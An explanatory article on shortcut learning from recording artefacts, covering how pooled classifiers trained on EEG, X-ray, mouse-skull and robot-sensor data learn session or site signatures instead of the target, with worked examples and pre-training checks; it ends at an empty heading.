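# Shortcut learning from recording artefacts: how a pooled classifier comes to read the session instead of the signal

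## What a recording shortcut is

A neural network trained on recordings can often predict their labels from traces of how, when or from whom the recordings were taken. A rule that does this is a recording shortcut. In *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell Parkinson's patients from healthy people by their EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp. It reached an F1 score of 98.35% (F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms). They then shuffled the diagnoses among the 50 subjects, so that the labels no longer had anything to do with the disease, and trained again. The network still scored 98.15%, because it had learned to recognise each person and the label that went with them.

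This worked because the training and test data both contained parts of every person's recording. Wang and colleagues created that overlap on purpose, but many published studies have the same overlap by accident.

### Terms

A *recording session* is one continuous period of data collection with one set-up, such as one subject recorded on one day with one device. Researchers usually cut a session into many short samples, often a few seconds long, and train on those. A *group* is any unit whose samples share recording conditions. Sessions, subjects, hospitals and devices are all groups, so one sample can belong to several.

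The *target* is the variable the classifier should predict from the signal, such as the presence of Parkinson's disease. The *label* is whatever the data set records for a sample. Normally the two agree. In the shuffled data they were entirely unrelated, which makes the experiment informative.

A *recording artefact* is a feature of the data that comes from the recording process rather than the target, such as mains hum, a loose electrode or the gain of an amplifier. A session's artefacts and its subject's personal traits together make up the *session signature*, which distinguishes that session from others. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) work with scans of mouse skulls and separate technical acquisition (scanner, protocol, operator), study design (how each study bred or chose its animals) and biological background (strain,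 sex, age) from the target. They count only technical acquisition as an artefact in the strict sense. An animal's strain is real biology, but a classifier can exploit strain as well as it can a scanner, and it is often impossible to tell which the classifier has used. Wang and colleagues say they do not know what the identifying features in their EEG data are, or whether these would persist from one day to another.

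A *pooled classifier* is one network with one output layer, trained on samples from all groups together. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts the label in the data at hand but does not depend on the target and fails on other data.

### Two conditions

A classifier can use the session as a shortcut only if a sample's session can be identified from the signal and the session predicts the label.

Recognising the session is usually easy. When Wang and colleagues used the same network to identify which of the 50 people a sample came from, it scored 98.59%, slightly higher than on the two-way disease classification. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a network could identify the hospital system behind a chest X-ray for more than 99.9% of the images from each of two large sources. So it is sensible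 to assume that the first condition holds unless somebody has shown otherwise.

Whether the session predicts the label depends on who recorded what, and when. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) isolates this condition by varying the EEG reference. EEG voltages are differences from a reference, and one can recompute the same recording against the average of all electrodes, a single electrode at the top of the head, or the ears without changing the brain activity or the diagnosis. In one arm, training data with a particular reference came mostly from abnormal recordings, and in the other, reference and diagnosis were independent. The classifier from the first arm got steadily worse as the test data moved from the training association to its reverse, while the classifier from the second did not get worse, although the reference was just as visible in its data.

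The two conditions make a shortcut available. Whether a given network takes it is a further question, which depends on what training favours.

### A toy data set

Take two sessions of 100 samples each.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Session A | 80 | 20 |
| Session B | 20 | 80 |

The rule "A is positive, B is negative" correctly labels 80 of the 100 samples in each session, so its accuracy is 80%. Guessing without knowing the session or the signal would have an expected accuracy of 50%, since there are 100 samples of each label. But the rule uses only the session, so it can't distinguish positives from negatives within one. In session A it gets all 80 positives right and all 20 negatives wrong, and in session B it gets all 80 negatives right and all 20 positives wrong.

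A *within-session score* can expose this. It is performance computed inside each session and then averaged, so that differences between sessions cannot raise it. Plain accuracy is unsuitable here because always answering "positive" is still right 80 times in 100 within session A. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positives and on negatives, is 50% in both sessions, which is chance level.

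A pooled score of 80% on these data could therefore come from a network that detects only the session, one that ignores the session and detects the target imperfectly, or one that relies on some mixture of the two.

Schuler and Schuler report a real example. Their pool holds 5,814 mouse skulls from 23 studies, and the task is to separate mutants from controls. A network given the scans reached an accuracy of 0.872, and a classifier given only the name of the contributing study reached 0.874. The similar scores do not prove that the network relied on the study, but its mistakes are stronger evidence that it did. The studies that contributed both kinds of mouse had roughly four mutants for each control, much like session A, and the network misclassified 68% of their test controls as mutants. It misclassified 4% of the controls from studies with no mutants.

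### How labels and groups fall together

How much the session gives away depends on the layout of the data. With two labels, the best accuracy available from the session alone is the sum, over sessions, of w × max(p, 1 − p), where w is the session's share of all samples and p is its share of positives. For two sessions of equal size:

| Layout | A: positive / negative | B: positive / negative | Accuracy from session alone |
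|---|---|---|---|
| One-class groups | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100% |
| Unequal label rates | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 80% |
| Balanced groups | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% |
| Balanced, recorded in blocks | 50 / 50, in separate stretches | 50 / 50, in separate stretches | 50%, but up to 100% from the stretch |

**One-class groups** are groups whose samples all carry the same label. In most disease studies each subject is such a group, since a person either has Alzheimer's disease, for example, or does not. Identity therefore determines the label for every subject in the training set. It should not help with a new person unless something else about the recording correlates with the diagnosis. *CRCC* (2026), a multi-site EEG paper, describes one site that recorded its patients and healthy controls in separate periods and settings, so a new person's recording still shows which period it came from. Personal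 traits can cause a similar problem. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, point out that a high score on new subjects could reflect a true marker of disease, stable traits that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in that cohort, or an entanglement of the two.

**Unequal label rates**, as in the toy data, make the session partly useful for predicting the label, though accuracy may not improve. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health. Both rates are below one half, so the best yes-or-no guess is "no pneumonia" at either place, and the formula above gives no gain from knowing the hospital. But ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one and 0.5 is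 guessing.

**Balanced groups** contain the labels in the same proportions, so group identity carries no information about the label. Zech and colleagues tested this by drawing cohorts from the two hospitals that differed only in how the disease was distributed between them. With pneumonia at 5% in both, the network did about as well at a third hospital system as on its own test data. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on its own test data but not at the third system. The EEG data of Wang and colleagues allow an even closer comparison, since each of the 50 subjects also heard both ordinary and unusual tones during the recording. When the task was to tell which kind of tone a person had just heard, shuffling the labels brought the score down to chance (49.77%), even for people in the training data, because knowing the person did not help predict the tone.

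**Blocks inside a session** can undo this protection. A block is a stretch of a session in which the experimental condition, and so the label, stays fixed. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), trials close together in time share slow drifts, changes in the electrical contact between electrode and skin, and the background state of the brain. Each block therefore has its own signature, which may be enough for the network to predict the label even when the session alone gives no information about it.

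Such blocks are easy to create by accident. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) built a balanced set for detecting epileptic seizures by matching each patient's seizure data with an equal amount of seizure-free data from the beginning of the patient's recordings. A network could in principle partly separate the two classes by telling early data from late data. Their results don't show that their network did this, but matching the amounts of data for each patient would not have prevented it.

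### Overfitting, leakage and shift

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule relies on details of the training samples that do not recur in fresh samples from the same source, so it works on the training data but fails on a test set from the same distribution. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when the data differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works in both cases. The paper gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess once the shapes moved. The session rule behaves the same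 way on the toy data. It scores 80% on fresh samples from A and B, so the gap between training and test scores that usually reveals overfitting never appears. Collecting ten times as much data from the same two sessions in the same proportions does not help either.

Data leakage is a fault in the evaluation in which information about the test set gets into training and makes the score too high. In EEG it usually happens through a *segment-wise split*, a random division of samples that lets one group appear in both the training set and the test set. A *group-wise split* keeps each group entirely in one set. With one-class groups, leakage and the shortcut occur together, because the shortcut uses the leaked group identity to predict the class. Either can also occur alone. Choosing the most informative electrodes on the whole data set before splitting it is leakage but involves no session signature.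 At the site with separate recording periods for patients and controls, the shortcut still raises the test score even when no person appears in both sets. Wang and colleagues note that a group-wise split stops a network from using subject identity to score well at test time but does not stop it from learning identity during training.

A shift is a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is used on. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, treat every subject as a separate distribution of signals and labels, so any new subject brings a shift. This can make a classifier less accurate even if it has learned the real signal instead of a shortcut, because a seizure or a happy mood shows up at different places, frequencies and strengths in different people.

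*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines the particular kind of shift that makes a shortcut fail. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but during use it carries none. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. In the toy data, the session signature is the spurious part, and its link with the label changes. Wang and colleagues warn that methods built only to reduce variability between subjects may therefore leave the shortcut untouched.

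### Shared layers and output heads

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. *Shared layers* process samples from all groups with the same weights, which are the numbers set during training. The *output head* is the last layer or layers, which turn the resulting features into a prediction. A pooled classifier has a single head for all groups. A *per-group head* serves only one group, such as the recordings from one session. A mail service, for instance, could use the same layers to read everybody's messages but give each user a separate head for detecting spam, because people differ in what they consider spam.

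### Where the idea comes from

Molecular biologists encountered this problem early and called it batch effects. Measurements of genes and proteins vary with the day of processing, the lot of chemicals and the technician. This mostly adds noise if every batch contains both cases and controls, but if the cases are processed on one day and the controls on another, the effect of the disease can't be separated from the effect of the day. In the early 2000s, critics of a blood test for ovarian cancer based on protein patterns showed that disease status and processing day were closely linked in the underlying data. The US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test's use pending further validation.

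In machine learning the idea has had many names. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) used the term identity confounding for cases where a model recognises the subject instead of the disease. Geirhos and colleagues then brought together scattered work, including studies of dataset bias and the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner), under the general name shortcut learning. Their examples include rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. More recent papers name special cases again. Lin and colleagues describe an "identity trap" in EEG, and Schuler and Schuler describe "source-nested label confounding", which occurs in pooled data when most labels come from only one or a few of the contributing studies.

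## Why training favours the session over the signal

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training data. How fast the network learns a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and on how strongly and how often it appears in the input. Session signatures tend to be strong and always present.

### Where session signatures come from

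Fluid, bone and skin weaken the brain's voltages before they reach the scalp, so an EEG amplifier has to detect changes of less than a millionth of a volt. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* points out that equipment this sensitive also picks up much besides brain activity.

Some of this comes from impedance, the opposition that the contact between electrode and skin presents to the current. High impedance weakens and distorts the EEG and adds noise, according to *Design and Validation of Low-Cost, Portable Impedance Analyzer System*, and a mismatch between electrodes lets in more hum from power lines. Impedance depends on the person's skin and how well it was prepared. In *The Nencki-Symfonia electroencephalography/event-related potential dataset*, one participant's average impedance stayed between 2.0 and 3.6 kilohms over four tasks, and another's between 7.9 and 9.4. Impedance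 can also change over a day. In *Around the Clock*, people wore an electrode patch for nearly 24 hours, and the impedance at one electrode fell between the afternoon and the next morning.

The electrode also produces a voltage where its metal meets the gel or sweat. *Analysis of a Low-Cost EEG Monitoring System and Dry Electrodes* names this voltage as a source of large, slow drifts in a signal that normally stays within 100 microvolts of zero. The Nencki-Symfonia recordings, whose makers did not filter out slow changes, drift heavily for some participants and electrodes but not for others.

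Recordings also differ from person to person. *Toward precision EEG* (Korisky, Rabinovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists anatomy, head size and electrode position among the things that shape an individual's brain responses. Lin and colleagues found that in two large pretrained EEG networks, the 1/f background, the smooth decline in EEG power from low to high frequencies, also carries information about identity.

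Recording devices also leave marks on the data. A device's amplifier multiplies every voltage sample by the same factor, called the gain. *Systems, Subjects, Sessions* (Melnik, Legkov and colleagues, 2017) compared four EEG systems with sampling rates from 128 to 1,024 readings per second and reference electrodes in different places. One system had built-in filters that removed everything above 43 Hz, and another marked each event 11 milliseconds late. The researchers recorded four people three times on each system and measured the size of the averaged brain responses. Differences between people accounted for 32% of the variance, differences between systems for 9%, and repeat sessions for 1%.

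That last figure may understate how much sessions differ in the data a network receives, which are usually single trials or short windows. Melnik and colleagues had already filtered out slow drift and line noise, and averaging over hundreds of trials removes much of what remains. They also finished all the recordings on one system before starting with the next, so their 9% for systems includes whatever else changed between those periods. In *EEGs Vary Less Between Lab and Home Locations*, Mikkelsen, Tabar and colleagues (2021) recorded 20 people four times in the laboratory and four times at home, and also found that the location mattered considerably less than the person.

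In practice these sources occur together. Korisky and colleagues used their research-grade system in a shielded room at a university, a dry-electrode headset in a classroom at Stanford, and a consumer headset on ninth-grade pupils at an Israeli high school. This suited their aim of testing whether brain responses persist across such differences. But in a pooled data set, device, room and age would together identify each group of recordings, and a classifier could use any of the three.

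Sound recordings have the same problem. A microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, a codec (the file's compression method) discards parts of the spectrum, and the room adds echo and background noise. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) emphasise in *SpurAudio* that background sound overlaps the target, so nobody can simply crop it away like the background of a photograph.

Most of these marks are present in every sample of a session and change little while it lasts, whereas the wanted signal is often weak and intermittent. In *Around the Clock*, the averaged brain response reached twice the level of the noise only after about 150 good trials. If averaging reduces noise by the square root of the number of trials, as it does for independent noise, the response in a single trial is about one sixth the size of the noise. A seizure or a machine fault may be much stronger than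 that while it lasts but absent from most of the recording.

### The toy data under logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier for showing how the session and the signal compete during training. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Here it receives two features from the toy data. The session feature is +1 in session A and −1 in session B. The signal is normally distributed with unit variance, and its mean is +0.25 for positives and −0.25 for negatives in both sessions.

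Code the label as +1 or −1 too. The gradient, meaning the push on a feature's weight, is then the average over all samples of

(1 − probability given to the correct label) × label × feature.

The first factor is the classifier's remaining error on a sample, so samples it already classifies correctly and confidently barely change the weights.

| | Session feature | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 80% | 60% |
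| Average of label × feature | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gradient at zero weights | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Gradient once the session is fitted | 0 | 0.08 |

The signal alone gives 60% because a normal variable with mean 0.25 and unit variance is positive 60% of the time. Label and session feature agree in 160 of the 200 samples and disagree in 40, so their product averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. The product of label and signal averages 0.25, the class mean. At zero weights the classifier gives every label a probability of one half, which halves both averages, so the initial gradient is 2.4 times as large for the session weight as for the signal weight.

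Suppose training now fits the session first. The best weight for the session feature alone is ln 4 (about 1.39), which makes the classifier assign 80% probability to "positive" in A and to "negative" in B. The error is 0.2 on the 160 samples that follow the session rule and 0.8 on the 40 that break it. These errors cancel in the session feature's gradient (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0), so its weight stops changing. The average error falls from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the signal's gradient is 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08. The signal is as informative as before, but the classifier learns it more slowly because the average error is smaller.

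Half of the signal's remaining gradient comes from the 40 exceptions. When each group contains only one class, there are no exceptions, and the session's weight can keep growing for as long as training lasts. When that weight reaches 3, the model gives every sample's correct label a probability of 95%, and the signal's gradient has fallen to 0.012. If the signal were present in only half the samples of each class, all its gradients would be half as large.

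In the toy data, 0.08 is still more than zero, so logistic regression does eventually learn the signal. Its weights settle at 1.39 for the session and 0.5 for the signal, the best possible combination for these data. But the signal outweighs the session only when it lies more than 2.77 units from zero on the opposite side, which happens in about 2 in 1,000 samples. The classifier's decisions still follow the session almost every time, so pooled accuracy stays at 80% and balanced accuracy within a session stays at about 50%.

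If the session predicts the label better than the signal does in the training data, a good learner will rely on it, so part of the problem arises even when training has no flaws. Neural networks can add to the problem by relying on a shortcut more than its predictive value justifies.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) turned the loose idea that networks prefer simple rules into a testable one. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if positives lie above a threshold and negatives below it, and six if positives and negatives alternate in seven bands.

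They then built data with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and many banded features that each allowed 100%. The networks they trained reached about 95% on test data. When they shuffled the simple feature among samples, accuracy fell to chance, so the networks had ignored the better features. The networks could learn those features, since they reached 100% on the same number of samples when the simple feature was removed. For a related data set, Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) learns to rely almost entirely on the simple feature.

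In the toy data the session was the better predictor, but here the model relied on a worse predictor because it was simpler. A constant offset or a difference in gain is probably simple in this sense, and a brain response that varies in timing, place and shape probably is not, although nobody has counted the pieces for EEG.

The strength of this bias is still open to dispute. In an image version of the experiment, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to identify the label. Shah and colleagues found that four standard image networks used only the digit; replacing the photograph did not change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same pictures, treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and reports that networks generally attend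 to the photograph. The two results may be compatible, since a network can contain information that its final answer does not use.

The cause is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how networks change during training, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of the classes, then differences in how inputs vary together, and later more complex patterns. That order would favour a session signature that shifts the average. But the paper also raises the possibility that networks favour whatever occurs disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be common. For recordings, the two explanations predict much the same thing because the session's marks are usually both simple and constant.

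### Gradient starvation

The fall from 0.125 to 0.08 is a mild case of *gradient starvation*, in which learning one feature removes the errors from which the network would have learned another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers one feature present in every sample of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

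Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made this precise for very wide networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and the one logistic regression minimises. A feature's strength measures how easily the network can respond to it. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when the two differ in strength and training couples them, so that learning one changes the errors from which the network learns the other.

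Their main experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test data, so it could learn the shapes when there was no colour to use.

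Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident from colour alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned the colours, but it had also learned the shapes, which had more influence on its predictions. This supports the starvation account, but they tuned the penalty using the test conditions, which a researcher could not do for an unknown new session.

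More recent theory suggests that starvation is only part of the explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed data in which most samples cluster by a shortcut. The shortcut is among the features a network learns fastest, and it keeps a large influence after training. It can dominate even under the penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues, which restrains the network's tendency to seek a large margin between the classes. Lim and colleagues therefore conclude that this tendency is not the only cause.

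LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the competition throughout training. In their data, the true label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of samples. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network fits most samples using the shortcut, the errors shrink and learning of the signal stalls. They proved that if λ is small enough, the trained network is almost always right where the shortcut holds and almost always wrong where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

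In their simulations with a larger λ, the signal caught up later in training, and the network came to classify both kinds of sample correctly. The shortcut remained, though, with some units carrying the signal and others the shortcut. In a simplified model of a single unit, they found that the signal's growth rate is 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.44 for the toy data, where λ is 0.2, and 0.09 with only 1% exceptions, about a fifth of the speed. It approaches zero as the exceptions vanish, so one-class groups are the worst case here too.

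### Predictive and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) divide a feature's "strength" into two properties. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden features and varied availability by amplifying one feature relative to the other or by applying extra nonlinear transformations to it. They compared how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would.

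When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive, as with a shortcut that was 85% predictive but amplified 64 times as strongly as the 90% feature. Similarly, when the colours of a circle and a square in an image both indicated the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive.

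Multiplying the session feature in the toy data by 10 leaves its information unchanged but raises its gradient from 0.30 to 3.0. Each training step then changes the weight ten times as much, and each unit of weight changes the output ten times as much, so the classifier initially learns the session a hundred times faster. An amplifier with a different gain, or a drift much larger than the brain response, gives the session feature this kind of advantage.

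Linear models showed little of this bias in the experiments. Adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and more layers made it stronger. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for an idealised two-layer case, that availability biases a nonlinear network but not a linear one. Logistic regression on the toy data is therefore a mild case, because its final weights are exactly those the statistics justify. A deep network trained on real recordings may rely on the session more than we would expect from the 80% and 60%.

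*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) supports the same distinction for images in which texture matters. The networks learned from a few coarse components of the image, although the many fine components predicted the label better.

A network trained on EEG may still learn more than the session. Li and colleagues note that even when identity fully determines the label in training, results on new subjects often exceed chance. They take this as a sign that the networks also learn some task features shared across people, although traces of the site or recording period could also raise these scores.

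### Would a larger network help?

A larger network may not prevent these failures, even if it has the capacity to learn both the session and the signal. The networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments could learn the complex features but still relied on simpler ones, and in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, greater depth made the bias worse.

Much larger models also learn shortcuts. Abu Ayoub and colleagues mixed target sounds with unrelated backgrounds that were 8 decibels quieter, then asked classifiers to learn new sounds from one or five examples. Many methods did much worse when the pairing of sound and background changed between the examples and the test, and using large pretrained audio networks did not solve the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that shared their fine-tuning data. The smallest picked up accidental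 correlations most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied models that score other models' answers and found that going from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised overall accuracy but did not remove the reliance on shortcuts.

These tasks differ from EEG classification, and a larger network sometimes helps a little. But with the same training data, using the session lowers the training loss just as much for a larger network as for a smaller one.

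### Would more data help?

Adding more samples from the same sessions in the same proportions does not remove the shortcut, because the gradients are averages and stay at 0.30 and 0.125.

Extra samples may make matters worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. For a given rule, the first number is fixed and the second grows with the number of samples, so more data favour rules that are more complex but predict better.

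The effect of more data depends on which rule predicts better. If the true signal does, a small data set favours the shortcut and a larger one favours the signal. If recognising the recording environment improves prediction, the model eventually learns to do so, however complicated it is. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with coloured digits, to which they added watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn. As the data grew, networks moved from colour to shape in the first case and from shape to watermarks in the second. The data sizes at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions.

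The toy data belong to the second case. Knowing the session leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each label, compared with 0.96 for the signal, so adding samples from A and B strengthens the evidence that the session is the better predictor.

Adding sessions does help if their labels are split differently. If we add session C, recorded with A's amplifier but with 20 positives and 80 negatives, and session D, recorded with B's amplifier but with 80 positives and 20 negatives, the amplifier no longer predicts the label. Its gradient at zero weights drops from 0.30 to zero, while the signal's gradient stays at 0.125.

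A network that can tell all four sessions apart could still score 80% by remembering which label is common in each. But it would have to learn four signatures instead of one difference between amplifiers, and with 400 sessions it would have to learn 400. Marty and colleagues found that networks took longer to switch to the watermarks when there were more different ones to memorise. Many sessions with few samples each should therefore protect better than a few sessions with many, though these experiments used images, not recordings. Adding sessions does not weaken the link between amplifier and diagnosis if every new session repeats the old pattern, for example because the clinic always records patients on one amplifier and healthy controls on the other.

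## Checking the data before training

Before training, a researcher can check the records kept with the data to see whether new sessions repeat an old pattern. The check has four steps.

1. Count the samples of each label in every session, subject, device, site and day.
2. Predict the label from group membership alone.
3. Train a classifier to name the session from the signal, and test it on data recorded at a different time from its training data.
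4. Repeat step 3 after removing level, scale and duration, to learn what the signature consists of.

Steps 1 and 2 show whether the session predicts the label, without using any signals. Steps 3 and 4 show whether a classifier could identify the session.

### Counting the labels

*FactoryNet* (2026) is a collection of 56,591 task executions by industrial machines, about three quarters of them simulated. Its makers also recorded two real robot arms, both in normal operation and with faults they had introduced on purpose, such as extra weight or an obstacle. The target is whether a run contains a fault. These are the sessions in which one of the arms, a KUKA KR10, picked up and placed parts:

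| Recording source | Day | Normal runs | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 205 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 353 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 242 |
| 3 | 6 | 44 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 214 |
| 5 | 7 | 42 | 288 |

Five of the seven sessions contain runs of only one class. Only the last two allow a comparison of normal and faulty runs under the same conditions, and together they have just 62 normal runs.

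The count should cover every recorded variable, because even in a session with both labels, another variable can still predict the label. On day 7, for example, the faulty runs used a lower speed setting than the normal ones. In Schuler and Schuler's mouse skull data, some mutations came from the same study and the same mouse strain, but the number of mutated gene copies an animal carried separated these mutations almost completely.

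Data set names are not a reliable way to define groups, because two data sets with different names may contain the same people. Kanai (2026), in *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment*, pooled public EEG data and found that some entries were converted or mirrored copies of others.

### Predicting the label from the group

The best accuracy available to a classifier that knows only the session is

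sum over sessions of (session's share of all samples) × (share of the commonest label in that session).

This formula extends the one used for the toy data to any number of labels. For example, if four sessions of 100 samples each have 90, 70, 40 and 20 positives, the most common label in each makes up 90%, 70%, 60% and 80% of its samples. The sessions are equally large, so the formula gives the plain average, 75%. Always guessing "positive" gives 55%, because 220 of the 400 samples are positive, so knowing the session raises accuracy by 20 percentage points.

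For the KR10 sessions the formula gives 95.7%, against 76.9% for always guessing "faulty".

The formula overstates how well small groups predict the label. If someone labelled 50 sessions of two samples each by tossing a coin, it would give about 75%, because about half the pairs would match by chance. It is safer to find each group's most common label in the training data and measure how accurately it predicts the labels in the test data.

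Accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem at all when the same label is the most common in every group, as with the pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a better measure here. Many papers shorten it to AUC. Most classifiers give each sample a score and label it positive if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also produces more false alarms. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly labelled positive at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half, so perfect separation gives 1.

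Scoring each sample by its session's share of positives gives the AUROC obtainable from the session alone. For the four sessions above, it is 0.80.

*FactoryNet* reports this measure for several kinds of group. For the other arm, a UR3, the program the robot was running is enough to predict faults with an AUROC of 0.745. For the KR10, the recording source gives 0.818 and the calendar day gives 0.937. Even within a single UR3 program, the day gives 0.90. None of these predictions uses a sensor reading. On day 7, which has both labels, the speed setting alone gives 0.73 in one half of the session and 0.78 in the other.

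The same approach works with many labels. Schuler and Schuler trained a second network to identify which of 16 genes was altered in a mutant mouse, and it was right for 84.8% of the test animals. A simple classifier given only recorded details such as study, strain and sex was right for 72.0%. Each label came from only one study, and six were the only label in their study. Schuler and Schuler argue that the network should be compared with the 72.0% figure, since almost any network would look good against random guessing among 16 labels.

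### Why this is a warning level

A network that scores 75% in this example may have used only the session or may have detected the target imperfectly, as with the 80% in the toy data. If it scores clearly higher on test data, it must be using something besides the session, although that could be a finer group such as a block. A lower score doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a network can also use the session imperfectly.

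A classifier's accuracy can be far below what identifying the data set alone would allow, as Kanai's data show. The final test had ten mental tasks from seven data sets, five of which contributed one task each. If all tasks count equally, identifying the data set perfectly would allow an accuracy of 70%. The best network reached 30.13%, where chance is 10%. It had never trained on labelled examples of the conditions in the test, so it could not have memorised which data set went with which task.

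That network scored 50.34%, practically chance, at distinguishing two tasks from the same data set, thinking and breath-counting meditation. We would expect this if its success had come from differences between data sets. But as Kanai points out, two quiet mental activities may just be hard to tell apart in eight seconds of EEG from one channel.

Low accuracy from metadata alone can also mislead. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) studies question-answering benchmarks in which each question comes with evidence that should support the answer. On one synthetic data set, the full system did no worse when the evidence was replaced, even though metadata alone reached only 64% of the system's accuracy. Finding out what a trained network relies on requires testing the network itself, for instance with probes.

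### Naming the session from the signal

For step 3, the test data should come from a different time than the training data. If the data are split at random, a classifier can use shared drift to match a test sample to a training sample recorded seconds earlier. It can then identify the session even if the session as a whole has no signature, which is what this step is meant to check. Training on the early part of each session and testing on the late part, with a gap in between, avoids this problem.

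The session classifier must also be unable to use the target. In the toy data, a perfect detector of the target would name the session correctly 80% of the time by answering "A" for positives and "B" for negatives. Running the test separately for each label prevents this. It also helps to shuffle the session names and train again. If the score does not fall to chance, the procedure contains a mistake.

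Gonschorek, Oesterle and colleagues (2026) ran a careful version of this step in *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses*. Their data cover more than 80,000 cells in mouse retinas, recorded by eight experimenters over nine years on three set-ups. They trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict the recording conditions from one cell's responses to changing light and a moving bar. Training and test cells came from different dates, except when the forests were predicting the session.

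| What the classifier had to name | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| Which of two experimenters | up to about 66% | 50% |
| Which of two sessions by one experimenter | about 55–70% | 50% |
| Younger or older animal | 59.0% | 50% |
| Sex of the animal | near chance | 50% |

For the session test, they trained on cells from one area of the retina and tested on cells from another area recorded the same day. They recorded a different mouse on each date, so the signature may come partly from the animal, and they do not present it as purely technical.

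The apparent effect of age on the responses weakened when Gonschorek and colleagues tested on an experimenter whose recordings were not in the training data. They conclude that the effect mostly reflected differences between experimenters.

These accuracies are modest, but each prediction used the averaged responses of a single cell. A network given all the cells from a session at once would probably recognise the session more easily.

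### What the signature consists of

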